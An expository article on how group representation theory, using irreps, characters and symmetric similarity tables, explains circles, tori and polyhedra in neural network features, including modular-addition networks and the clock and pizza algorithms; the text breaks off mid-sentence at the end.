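# Group representation theory as an explanation of the geometry of learned features

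## What are groups and irreducible representations, and what is claimed about networks?

Group representation theory is the part of mathematics that studies symmetries using matrices. A symmetry is a move that leaves something looking the same, such as a quarter turn of a square. A matrix is a grid of numbers that can be multiplied with other matrices by fixed rules. Each move is assigned a matrix so that carrying out two moves in a row corresponds to multiplying their matrices. This turns questions about symmetry into questions in linear algebra. Physicists use the method, for instance, to work out which particles the standard model allows.

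Researchers who study how neural networks work internally have also taken up representation theory. A network stores what it has learned about a word or a number as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. The points for related things often form a recognisable figure. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that in language models, months, weekdays and hues lie on loops, and historical years lie along a rippled curve. Small networks that learn clock arithmetic also place numbers on circles. One proposed explanation is that such figures arise from a group of symmetries in the task or the data, and that training finds the group's smallest building blocks, its irreducible representations.

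Two small groups are enough to introduce the vocabulary: the turns of a twelve-hour clock and the symmetries of an equilateral triangle.

### Groups, actions and cosets

A group is a set of reversible transformations in which doing any two in a row gives another transformation in the set. The product gh means "first h, then g". Composition must be associative, there must be an identity element e that changes nothing, and every g must have an inverse g⁻¹ that undoes it.

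The clock group C₁₂ consists of the turns of a clock hand by 0 to 11 hours. Composing two turns means adding their hours and wrapping round at twelve, so a turn of nine hours followed by one of five equals a turn of two. The order of the turns doesn't matter, so the group is abelian, or commutative.

*Group Theory in Physics* (2024) places the corners of the triangle at A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2) and C = (−1/2, −√3/2). Six moves map the triangle onto itself. Besides the identity e, there is the anticlockwise turn r by 120 degrees, which sends A to B, B to C and C to A, and the double turn r². The reflection s in the horizontal axis keeps A fixed and swaps B with C. The other two are rs (s followed by r), which swaps A with B, and r²s, which swaps A with C. The order matters here, since r followed by s swaps A with C instead of A with B. The six moves produce each of the six arrangements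 of three letters exactly once, so this dihedral group, D₃, is the same group as S₃, the permutations of three objects.

A group action is a rule by which each group element moves the points of a set, such that applying two elements in turn has the same effect as applying their composition. The clock group acts on the hours and also on the months, where a shift by one sends December to January. The orbit of a point is the set of points the group can move it to, and its stabilizer is the set of elements that leave it fixed. Corner A of the triangle has orbit {A, B, C} and stabilizer {e, s}. January's orbit is all twelve months, and only the identity fixes it. When an action has a single orbit and only the identity fixes any point, as with the months, one can choose any point as a start and label each point by the element that moves the start to it. This labeling makes the months a copy of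 the group.

A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the clock turns {0, 3, 6, 9}. Shifting it by one hour gives {1, 4, 7, 10}, and by two hours {2, 5, 8, 11}. These three sets are the subgroup's cosets, which are equal in size and do not overlap. In the triangle group, the subgroup {e, s} has the cosets {e, s}, {r, rs} and {r², r²s}. Each coset contains the moves that send A to a particular corner, so the cosets correspond to the corners. In every action, the points of an orbit correspond to the cosets of a stabilizer, so the size of the orbit times the size of the stabilizer equals the size of the group. For the triangle, this gives 3 × 2 = 6.

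Sometimes cosets compose like group elements. For example, adding any member of {1, 4, 7, 10} to any member of {2, 5, 8, 11} gives a member of {0, 3, 6, 9}. The three cosets therefore form a smaller group, the quotient group, which amounts to reading the clock modulo 3. A subgroup whose cosets behave this way is called normal. The rotations {e, r, r²} form a normal subgroup of the triangle group, and the quotient has two elements, "rotation" and "reflection". The subgroup {e, s} is not normal. Its coset {r, rs} contains both r and rs, but doing r twice gives r² and doing rs twice gives e, which belong to different cosets.

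### Representations and irreps

A representation of a group assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). Machine-learning researchers also use "representation" for whatever a network's internal activity encodes, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) points out this clash. "Irrep", short for irreducible representation, has only the mathematical meaning.

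An easy way to build a representation of the triangle group is to write a number at each corner and let the six moves shuffle the numbers. This gives six 3×3 permutation matrices. The representation splits into two smaller ones, a line and a plane. If the three numbers are equal, no move changes them, so the line of vectors (t, t, t) stays in place. If they add up to zero, they still do after any shuffle, so every move maps the plane of such vectors to itself. A representation is irreducible when it contains no smaller subspace, apart from zero, that all its matrices map into itself, and both the line and the plane meet this condition.

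Maschke's theorem states that every representation of a finite group is a direct sum of irreps, so in a suitable basis all its matrices have the same block-diagonal form, with one irrep in each block. Singh (2010), in *Representation Theory of Finite Groups*, proves it by averaging. If the group maps a subspace W to itself, the proof takes any projection π onto W and averages ρ(t)⁻¹πρ(t) over every element t. The average still projects onto W and commutes with the whole group, so the vectors it sends to zero form a complementary subspace that the group also preserves. The argument needs inverses and a finite (or at least compact) set of elements to average over. Without compactness the theorem can fail. In Singh's counterexample, the real numbers under addition act on the plane by shears, which preserve a line but no complement to it.

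The triangle group has three irreps. The trivial irrep sends every element to the number 1. The sign irrep sends rotations to 1 and reflections to −1, so it depends only on an element's image in the two-element quotient. The two-dimensional irrep consists of the moves themselves, written as matrices acting on the plane of the triangle:

$$
\rho(e)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad
\rho(r)=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\quad
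\rho(r^2)=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},
$$

$$
\rho(s)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad
\rho(rs)=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\quad
\rho(r^2s)=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.
$$

This is the zero-sum plane of the shuffled numbers in another basis. There are no other irreps, because over the complex numbers the squares of the irreps' dimensions must add up to the size of the group, and 1² + 1² + 2² = 6.

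The character of a representation is the function that assigns to each group element the trace of its matrix, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. The character stays the same under a change of basis, so it is a convenient way to identify a representation.

| Irrep | Identity | Two rotations | Three reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Two-dimensional | 2 | −1 | 0 |

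The permutation matrices have the character 3, 0, 1, which is the sum of the top and bottom rows and confirms how they split. For real matrices of dimension d, the character is at most d, and it equals d only when ρ(g) is the identity matrix. The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose for networks depends on this fact.

### The clock's irreps are frequencies

Over the complex numbers every irrep of an abelian group has dimension one. For the clock there are twelve, one for each whole number k from 0 to 11:

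$$\rho_k(g)=e^{2\pi i k g/12}.$$

Moving the hand forward one hour multiplies the value by a fixed complex number of length one. So k is a frequency, the number of times the value goes around the unit circle while the hand goes around the dial once.

Networks mostly work with real numbers, where the frequencies k and 12 − k combine into a single plane that a turn of one hour rotates by 30k degrees. No line in that plane maps to itself, so the plane is irreducible over the real numbers, though it splits in two over the complex numbers. The clock thus has five rotating planes, for k = 1 to 5, and two one-dimensional real irreps: the trivial one, and k = 6, which alternates between 1 and −1. The dimensions add up to 12. Some of these irreps lose information. At k = 2, a turn of one hour becomes a 60-degree rotation, so turns of one hour and seven hours get the same matrix. Mathematicians call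 a representation faithful if different elements always get different matrices. Among the five planes, only those for k = 1 and k = 5 are faithful.

Fourier analysis splits a function into frequencies, and it extends to every finite group, with irreps in place of frequencies. The functions that assign a number to each group element form a space with as many dimensions as the group has elements, and the group acts on this space by permuting each function's values. This is the regular representation, and it contains each complex irrep as many times as the irrep has dimensions. For the triangle group, the six dimensions split into one for the trivial irrep, one for the sign irrep and four for the two-dimensional irrep, which occurs twice. Those four dimensions are its isotypic component, the part of the space made up of all copies of one irrep. The isotypic component is unique, but it can be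 split into two separate copies in infinitely many equally good ways.

The group Fourier transform is the change of basis that carries out the splitting. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, define it as

$$\hat f(\rho)=\sum_{g\in G} f(g)\,\rho(g)^{\dagger},$$

where the dagger means transpose and complex conjugate. On the clock this is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform. On the triangle group it turns six numbers into two single numbers and one 2×2 matrix. Let f be 1 on reflections and 0 on rotations, for example. Its trivial coefficient is 3, its sign coefficient is −3, and its 2×2 coefficient vanishes because the three reflection matrices add up to zero. The question "is this a reflection?" therefore involves only the two one-dimensional irreps.

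A function φ between sets on which a group acts is invariant if φ(g·x) = φ(x) for every g and x, and equivariant if φ(g·x) = g·φ(x) for every g and x. A point's distance from the centre of the triangle is invariant because no symmetry of the triangle changes it. The map that doubles a point's distance from the centre is equivariant because doubling and then rotating takes the point to the same place as rotating and then doubling.

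### What a network does with a group

Suppose a small network is trained to add hours on the clock. Each hour is input as a list of eleven zeros and a single 1, and the network looks up a learned vector for it, called the embedding. Each neuron in the hidden layer then takes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers and applies a fixed nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A final matrix converts the activations into logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights in all these steps to reduce the error. Levine (2026), in the glossary of *Math for AI Safety*, defines a feature as a hypothesized variable or property that the network encodes in its activations. A feature may be encoded in one neuron, or in a direction or plane to which many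 neurons contribute.

The group composition task generalises the clock sum. The network receives an ordered pair (a, b) of group elements and must output the product ab. There are 144 such pairs for the clock and 36 for the triangle. Chughtai and colleagues train their main network on 40% of a group's multiplication table and test it on the rest. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues extend the task to a sequence of k elements and prove that no purely linear network can solve it. Any two labels are equally far apart, so the labels don't encode a circle or a triangle, and any geometry in the embeddings has to come from training.

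### Three versions of the claim

Some papers that use group theory to explain learned geometry take the group from the task, others from the function the network should compute, and others from the statistics of the data. The same irreducible representations appear in all three cases, so the claims are easy to confuse.

**The task is a group operation.** Chughtai and colleagues propose that a network trained on group composition multiplies matrices. It maps a and b to ρ(a) and ρ(b) for some irrep ρ, computes the product ρ(ab), and gives each candidate answer c the logit tr ρ(abc⁻¹). This logit is the character of abc⁻¹, which peaks at the identity, so it is highest when c = ab. For the clock with frequency k, the embeddings hold cos(2πka/12) and sin(2πka/12), and the logit is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/12). For the triangle, the embeddings hold the entries of the matrices above. A single irrep gives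 the correct answer a higher logit than all others only if it is faithful; the sign irrep, for example, does not distinguish one rotation from another. The proposal predicts that the same few irreps will account for the embeddings, the neurons and the logits. It does not predict which irreps these will be, and Levine notes that researchers still find out which ones only after the fact.

**The function is invariant or equivariant.** For example, a network's input might be a pattern of twelve numbers round a dial, with an output that must stay the same when the pattern rotates. The network need not compute any product. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) prove in *Harmonics of Learning* that, under two conditions, if a network is invariant under a finite group, each neuron's weights form an irrep, up to a fixed linear map. The function must determine each neuron's weights up to a unitary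 change of basis (a complex rotation), and the weights must meet a technical condition that rules out degenerate cases. On the dial, a neuron's twelve weights would be a constant times a wave of a single frequency. If the weights are also orthonormal, together they make up the whole group Fourier transform, and one can recover the group's multiplication table from them. For equivariance, Schur's lemma, a standard result about irreps, gives the basic prediction. A linear map that commutes with the group cannot mix different irreps, so an equivariant linear layer on the dial can rescale a frequency or shift its phase, but cannot turn one frequency into another.

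**The data statistics are unchanged by a group acting on concepts.** Karkada and colleagues start from the co-occurrence matrix, a table of how often pairs of words appear near each other, corrected for how common each word is. They write P_xy for the probability that words x and y occur together and P_x for the probability of x alone, and define

$$M^{\star}_{xy}=\frac{P_{xy}-P_xP_y}{\tfrac12\,(P_{xy}+P_xP_y)}.$$

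They assume that this number depends only on the interval between the two months, so it is the same for January and February as for November and December. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the assumption to any finite group that acts on a family of words: M*(g·x, g·y) = M*(x, y) for every g in the group.

The step from the table to the embeddings relies on an earlier result about simple word-embedding models, which learn from co-occurrence alone. Their vectors approximate the leading eigenvectors of M*, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. When the table depends only on the interval d between months, with value C(d), its eigenvectors are the Fourier modes, and month m gets the coordinates

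$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2\lambda_k}{12}}\,\Bigl(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k m}{12},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k m}{12}\Bigr),\qquad \lambda_k=\sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos\tfrac{2\pi k d}{12},$$

in the plane of frequency k, for k from 1 to 5 and positive λ_k. For other groups, as Storan and colleagues prove, entries of the irrep matrices take the place of the sines and cosines. Three words that the triangle group permutes, for instance, must all co-occur equally often, and if each word's score with itself is higher than that, the words land on the corners of an equilateral triangle. This version also ranks the irreps, because the text determines C and C determines how large each figure is.

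The three versions overlap but are not equivalent. Group composition is equivariant, since replacing a by ga changes the answer from ab to g(ab), so a network that solves the task also computes an equivariant function. But a network that ignores rotations of an image computes no products. A group operation can also be present without any pattern in the pair statistics. In the full addition table of the clock, each pair of inputs occurs once, and so does each pair of an input and an answer, so a co-occurrence table would be uniform. The group structure appears only in the triples (a, b, a + b). Conversely, the pair counts for the months contain the cycle, although word-embedding models are not trained to add months.

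## Why would a symmetry arrange features in circles, tori and other orbits?

The sines and cosines that describe the months follow from an argument that uses only linear algebra. The argument applies to any finite group and any table of similarities that the group leaves unchanged.

### From similarities to orbits

Let S be a symmetric table of similarities between n items, such as co-occurrence scores or the inner products between a network's vectors for the items. A group acts on the items, and the permutation matrix Π_g moves the entry for item i to the place of item g·i. As with the word counts, we assume that S(g·i, g·j) = S(i, j) for every g in the group. The argument from here has four steps.

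1. Shuffling the items and then applying S gives the same result as applying S and then shuffling, so Π_g S = SΠ_g.
2. Suppose u is an eigenvector, with Su = λu. Then S(Π_g u) = Π_g(Su) = λ(Π_g u), so the shuffled vector is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The group therefore maps each eigenspace to itself, which makes the eigenspace a representation.
3. Write d orthonormal vectors that span the eigenspace as the columns of a matrix Φ. Its row i holds d numbers, which are the coordinates v_i of item i. Because the group preserves the eigenspace, shuffling the rows amounts to multiplying each of them by the d×d matrix T_g = ΦᵀΠ_gΦ, so that v_{g·i} = T_g v_i. This matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects the space without stretching it.
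4. If the group can carry item 1 to every other item, each item sits at T_g v₁ for some g. The items form the orbit of a single vector, and all lie at the same distance from the origin.

*Eigenpolytopes, Spectral Polytopes and Edge-Transitivity* (Winter, 2020) traces the third step to a 1978 theorem by Godsil about graphs. In that theorem, the table records which pairs of points are connected by an edge.

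If S has no negative eigenvalues, multiplying the coordinates in each eigenspace by √λ gives vectors whose inner products equal S. Any other set of vectors with the same inner products differs from this one only by a rotation or reflection. A network whose vectors have these similarities therefore contains these figures, however it learned them.

### Seven weekdays

Suppose the similarity between two weekdays is 1 for a day and itself, 0.5 for neighbouring days, 0.2 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart, counting round the week. The cyclic group C₇ leaves this table unchanged, so the eigenvectors are waves, as for the months, now with k cycles per week. The eigenvalues are

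$$\lambda_k=1+2\left(0.5\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}+0.2\cos\tfrac{4\pi k}{7}+0.1\cos\tfrac{6\pi k}{7}\right).$$

| Frequency k | Eigenvalue | Dimensions | Angle per day | Radius of circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.600 | 1 | none | none |
| 1 | 1.354 | 2 | 51.4° | 0.622 |
| 2 | 0.542 | 2 | 102.9° | 0.393 |
| 3 | 0.304 | 2 | 154.3° | 0.295 |

The eigenvector for k = 0 is constant and belongs to the trivial irrep. Storan and colleagues prove that subtracting the average of the seven vectors removes this component and leaves the others unchanged. In each of the three remaining planes, the days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius √(2λ_k/7), so the three radii are in the ratio 1 to 0.63 to 0.47.

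Only the first circle keeps the days in calendar order. On each of the others, consecutive days are far apart, and the lines joining them form a seven-pointed star. Winter shows the same effect for a cycle of five points, which forms a pentagon in one eigenspace and a pentagram in the other.

The complete figure occupies six dimensions. A plot of the first two principal components shows a circle because the plane for k = 1 holds 62% of the variance. If the three eigenvalues were equal, the seven days would form a regular simplex, with every day equally far from every other. *Symmetry without a manifold* (Kam, Bessafi and Cadet, 2026) proves this for a cycle of any prime length. A visible circle therefore requires both cyclic symmetry and similarity that falls off gradually with distance around the cycle, which gives the lowest frequency the largest eigenvalue.

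Calling seven separate points a "circle" also needs some care. A standard method estimates the dimension of a cloud of points from how the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours varies across the cloud. Kam and colleagues show that this ratio is the same at every point on the orbit of a finite group, so there is no variation for the method to use. When they added slight noise to an orbit, the estimated dimension was inversely proportional to the noise level, whereas a continuous torus gave a stable value near 2.

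### Products of cycles and full permutation symmetry

Now let the items be the 49 ordered pairs of weekdays, such as a course's start and end days. Let the similarity of two pairs be the similarity of their start days times that of their end days. The group is C₇ × C₇, which shifts the two days independently. The similarity matrix's eigenvectors are products of weekly waves, and its eigenvalues are products of the ones in the table.

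The constant vector has eigenvalue 2.6² = 6.76. The next eigenvalue, 2.6 × 1.354 = 3.52, occurs four times. Two of its dimensions place the start day on a circle and the other two place the end day on another, so the 49 pairs lie on a torus in the four dimensions together. The eigenvalue after that, 1.354² = 1.83, also occurs four times. Its dimensions form two planes, one in which the angle depends on the sum of the two days and one in which it depends on their difference. Either plane alone would show a circle with seven pairs at each point, and seeing a torus requires planes that track the two days independently.

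Karkada and colleagues prove the corresponding formula for lattices that wrap round in any number of directions. For two directions, the continuous version of the symmetry group is the product of two circle groups. *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026) uses this group for simulations whose space wraps round in both directions, but replaces each circle group with a cyclic group because the data sit on a grid.

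If every permutation of n items leaves the similarities unchanged, every item has the same similarity a with itself, and every pair of different items has the same similarity b. The constant vector is then an eigenvector of the similarity matrix with eigenvalue a + (n − 1)b, and all directions orthogonal to it share the eigenvalue a − b. These directions form one irrep of dimension n − 1, in which the items form a regular simplex and any two have cosine −1/(n − 1). A smaller group has the same effect if it can carry any ordered pair of different items to any other, since the similarity matrix then still has only two distinct values.

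So far the symmetry of S has been an assumption. Du, He and Su (2026), in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, derive it from the training targets in a simplified model of next-word prediction. They treat the network's final internal vectors and output weights as free variables of limited total size, and study the values that minimise prediction error. In one example, the prompt names the weekday on which a project starts, and the model must predict the day it ends. If shifting the start day only shifts the correct probabilities, the inner products between the optimal output vectors depend only on the distance between days. If the candidate answers are interchangeable, as three favourite colours might be, the output vectors form a regular simplex. These theorems describe the optimal solution, which training may not reach, but Du and colleagues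 found similar patterns in open language models.

### Rotations of the sphere and the cube

For points on a sphere, the natural assumption is that similarity depends only on the angle between two points. The group of all rotations is infinite but compact, so the argument still works, with integrals in place of sums. The eigenspaces consist of the spherical harmonics, which are the sphere's counterpart of sine waves. Those of degree ℓ fill 2ℓ + 1 dimensions. If C(t) is the similarity of two points whose angle has cosine t, their shared eigenvalue is

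$$\lambda_\ell=\tfrac12\int_{-1}^{1}C(t)\,P_\ell(t)\,dt,$$

where P_ℓ is a standard polynomial, the Legendre polynomial of degree ℓ.

If C(t) = (1 + t)²/4, which falls from 1 for identical points to 0 for opposite ones, the eigenvalues are 1/3 once, 1/6 three times and 1/30 five times, and the rest are zero. The harmonics of degree 1 are the coordinates x, y and z, so the points form a sphere in those three dimensions. The harmonics of degree 2 are functions such as xy and x² − y², which stay the same when all three coordinates change sign, so opposite points coincide in those five dimensions. A real set of concepts covers only some points of the sphere, and the theory of Storan and colleagues assumes that those points are evenly spread.

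The cube has 24 rotations, and their 3×3 matrices form an irrep. The orbit of a vector has 24 points divided by the size of the vector's stabilizer, so one irrep can produce several figures:

| Direction of the starting vector | Order of the stabilizer | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Corner of the cube | 3 | 8 vertices |
| Centre of a face | 4 | 6 face centres |
| Midpoint of an edge | 2 | 12 edge midpoints |
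| Any other direction | 1 | 24 points |

How the group permutes the items limits this choice. If a rotation g leaves item i in place, then T_g v_i = v_i, so every rotation in the item's stabilizer (the set of rotations that leave it in place) must fix v_i. When the rotations permute eight items like the corners of a cube, each item's stabilizer consists of the three turns about a diagonal, which fix only that diagonal, so the items have to form a cube in this irrep. More generally, Storan and colleagues show that each irrep appears in the table as many times as it has independent directions that the stabilizer fixes.

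The eight corners of the cube can be given the same similarities as the weekdays, with distance now counted in edges. Corners zero, one, two and three edges apart then have similarities 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The eigenvalues are 3.2 once, 1.2 three times, 0.4 three times and 0 once. In the eigenspace for 1.2, the corners form a cube. In the eigenspace for 0.4, they form a tetrahedron, with two opposite corners of the cube at each vertex. The similarities that gave circles for the weekdays give polyhedra here because a different group acts.

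Winter recovers the cube in this way using only a list of which corners share an edge. *Symmetric and Spectral Realizations of Highly Symmetric Graphs* (Winter, 2020) does the same for the dodecahedron, which also appears in recurrent networks trained to track a running product. The dodecahedron's edge table has two eigenvalues of multiplicity three, √5 and −√5. The first gives the ordinary dodecahedron, and the second gives a version in which neighbouring corners are far apart, as in a pentagram.

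### When the symmetry is only approximate

Similarities in real data never have an exact symmetry, so the table is S + E, where S is exactly symmetric under the group and E is the departure from that symmetry. By Weyl's inequality, E moves each eigenvalue of S by at most the largest absolute value of E's own eigenvalues. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, E turns an eigenspace by at most roughly that amount divided by the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue.

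As an example, raise the similarity of Saturday and Sunday from 0.5 to 0.7. One symmetry survives, the reflection that swaps Saturday with Sunday and Friday with Monday and leaves Wednesday in place. All real irreps of this two-element group are one-dimensional, so eigenvalues no longer have to come in pairs. After centering, they become:

| Frequency | Before | After | Long axis divided by short axis |
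|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.354, 1.354 | 1.452, 1.336 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.542, 0.542 | 0.582, 0.496 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.304, 0.304 | 0.308, 0.167 | 1.36 |

Each circle becomes roughly an ellipse, with the largest barely changed and the smallest badly distorted. The two smaller planes also mix with each other, because their original eigenvalues differ by only 0.24. Principal component analysis now returns definite axes, whereas on an exact circle any two perpendicular axes would do. The long axis of the first ellipse runs from Wednesday to the point midway between Saturday and Sunday. Storan and colleagues measured leading eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59 for the months in Wikipedia text, which give an ellipse about 17% longer than it is wide.

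Such split pairs occur wherever a symmetric matrix nearly has a symmetry. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) describes them in the matrix of second derivatives of a network's training error. A symmetry forces pairs of eigenvalues to be equal, and changing the network's architecture splits some of these pairs.

Changing a few entries of the matrix disturbs its leading eigenvectors less when the family of items is larger. Karkada and colleagues consider N words that all vary with the time of year. The leading eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow in proportion to N, while altering the 144 entries for pairs of months adds a perturbation E of fixed size, so the leading eigenvectors hardly change for large N.

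Features can form an ellipse even when the symmetry is intact. A rectangle, a rhombus and a square are linear transformations of one another, and Winter points out that their coordinates span the same space, although only the square has all the symmetries of a four-point cycle. A network layer that stretches one direction more than another can likewise turn a circle into an ellipse.

### What the symmetry leaves undetermined

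The group does not determine which irreps appear or how large they are. A symmetric table for seven items has 28 independent entries, and cyclic symmetry reduces them to four, one for each distance. Any four non-negative eigenvalues are then possible, so the days of the week could form one, two or three circles of any sizes. Networks that add numbers modulo a prime p have the same freedom. Kam and colleagues note that every non-empty set of frequencies gives an orbit of p distinct points.

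When an irrep occurs more than once, symmetry alone doesn't determine the starting vector either. Suppose six items are labelled by the six symmetries of a triangle, and item g sits at ρ(g)u, where ρ is the two-dimensional irrep and u is the starting vector. If u points at a corner of the triangle, the items coincide in pairs and form a triangle. Turning u by 30 degrees gives a regular hexagon, and smaller turns give hexagons whose sides alternate in length. The vectors u that occur are the eigenvectors of the 2×2 matrix Σ C(g)ρ(g), where C(g) is the similarity between item g and the identity item e. If all three reflections are equally similar to e, this matrix is a multiple of the identity, so any u can occur. *Group Symmetry and Covariance Regularization* (2011) describes the corresponding block structure for covariance matrices.

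A point's stabilizer may also leave the shape of its orbit undetermined. A truncated tetrahedron is a tetrahedron with its corners cut off. Each of its 12 vertices lies on one mirror plane and can move within that plane, with the others moving to match, so that the depth of the cuts changes but the figure keeps every symmetry of the tetrahedron. Winter uses this example to show that a single irrep can contain a continuous family of different shapes.

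The argument also does not imply that later layers use the group action. The matrix T_g exists whenever the similarities are symmetric, and it can be computed from the coordinates, but the network need not contain a component that multiplies by T_g. A model could place the weekdays on a circle and still answer "what day is three days after Friday?" from a memorised list of 49 sums. That list would work equally well if the days were arranged differently.

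## What do networks trained on modular addition learn?

Modular addition is the task where researchers have most closely tested whether a network computes with the circles it learns. It is addition on a clock with p hours, so the irreps are again frequencies.

### Grokking and the network of 2023

In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small networks on tables of modular arithmetic. Some networks soon got every training pair right but failed on unseen pairs, and then, after much more training, suddenly got those right too. The researchers called this delayed success grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a network that had grokked, and their findings led to the proposal that networks learn group representations.

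Their network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models. It takes the embeddings of a, b and an equals sign as input. An attention layer moves information from a and b to the position of the equals sign, in proportions that depend on the inputs. The result then passes through 512 neurons and the final matrix. The modulus was 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. Training included weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights. The network fitted its training pairs early and generalised after about 10,000 passes through them.

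One can write any function of 113 numbers as a constant plus 56 frequencies, so waves in the embeddings mean little by themselves. But only six frequencies had an appreciable size there, and the later layers used only five of them: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network does the following at each of the five, with w = 2πk/113:

1. The embeddings supply cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
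2. The attention layer and the neurons multiply these and combine the products into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), as in the school formulas for the sum of two angles.
3. The final matrix combines these with cos(wc) and sin(wc) to give each candidate answer c the value cos(w(a + b − c)), and adds up the values for the five frequencies.

The value in the last step is half the character that Chughtai and colleagues later proposed as the logit for every group.

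Ablations provide evidence that the network depends on these steps. Nanda and colleagues deleted or replaced parts of the computation and measured the loss, the average penalty for poor predictions. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while deleting any other frequency did not. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. The final matrix responds almost entirely to ten directions in the neuron activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Removing those ten directions raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing. Replacing 433 of the neurons with quadratic formulas in the sines and cosines of a single frequency raised the loss by only 3%.

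The ablations also show that for about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorises the training pairs and the five frequencies contribute nothing. From then until pass 9,400, performance with only the five frequencies improves steadily, although accuracy on unseen pairs barely changes. Weight decay then removes the memorised solution, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a related account in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one and weight decay favours the more efficient of the two.

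Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with some form of regularisation, but this requirement was specific to their set-up. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) used a simpler network, with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. It grokked under plain gradient descent with no explicit regularisation. Gromov also wrote down weights, made of single-frequency cosines, that solve the task exactly in the limit of infinitely many neurons.

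### The algorithm with modulus 7

Take a = 3 and b = 6, whose sum modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, the number 3 sits at 154.3 degrees on the circle and 6 at 308.6 degrees. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is the same direction as 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The logit of a candidate c is the cosine of the angle between this direction and c's own position, so it depends only on how far c is from the right answer:

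| Frequency | Right answer | Off by 1 | Off by 2 | Off by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 |
| Sum | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone puts the right answer ahead of its neighbours by 1 − cos(2π/7), or about 0.38. Each of the other two alone gives the same margin, but with different wrong answers in second place. Frequencies 1 and 2 together give a margin of 1.60, and all three give 3.5.

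With a larger modulus, a single frequency gives a much smaller margin. For a modulus of 113, the margin is only 0.0015, whereas the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network would give about 2.4 if equally weighted. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of random frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus. By its bound, four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of giving a margin above 0.4 when the modulus is 113.

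The number of frequencies a network uses depends on its architecture. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use all of them. Adding an embedding or another layer reduces the number to a few, and they say they do not know why this happens.

Multiplication modulo a prime is a useful test of whether networks simply prefer waves or find the irreps of the task's group. The powers of 3 modulo 7 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every nonzero number is a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents modulo 6. The group is cyclic, as it is for addition, but its irreps are waves as functions of the exponent. When the numbers are in their usual order, each irrep except the trivial one has equal strength at every nonzero frequency, by a classical result about Gauss sums. This is consistent with an earlier study of transformers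 trained on modular polynomials, including multiplication, which reported that the transformers used all frequencies with no clear sparse pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses a transformer trained on multiplication in the exponent basis.

### Clock and pizza

Two networks can learn the same circles and still combine them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had fixed attention that could only add the two embeddings. Both learned circles. They named the algorithm described by Nanda and colleagues the "clock" and argued that the network with fixed attention uses a different one, the "pizza".

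The pizza algorithm starts from the average of the two embeddings, a point inside the circle:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Bigl(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Bigr).$$

Up to a half turn, its direction is half the angle of a + b. To recover the whole angle, the network has to double it, and absolute values are enough for that because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Neurons that set negative values to zero can build absolute values easily, whereas the clock needs products of the inputs. The resulting logits are

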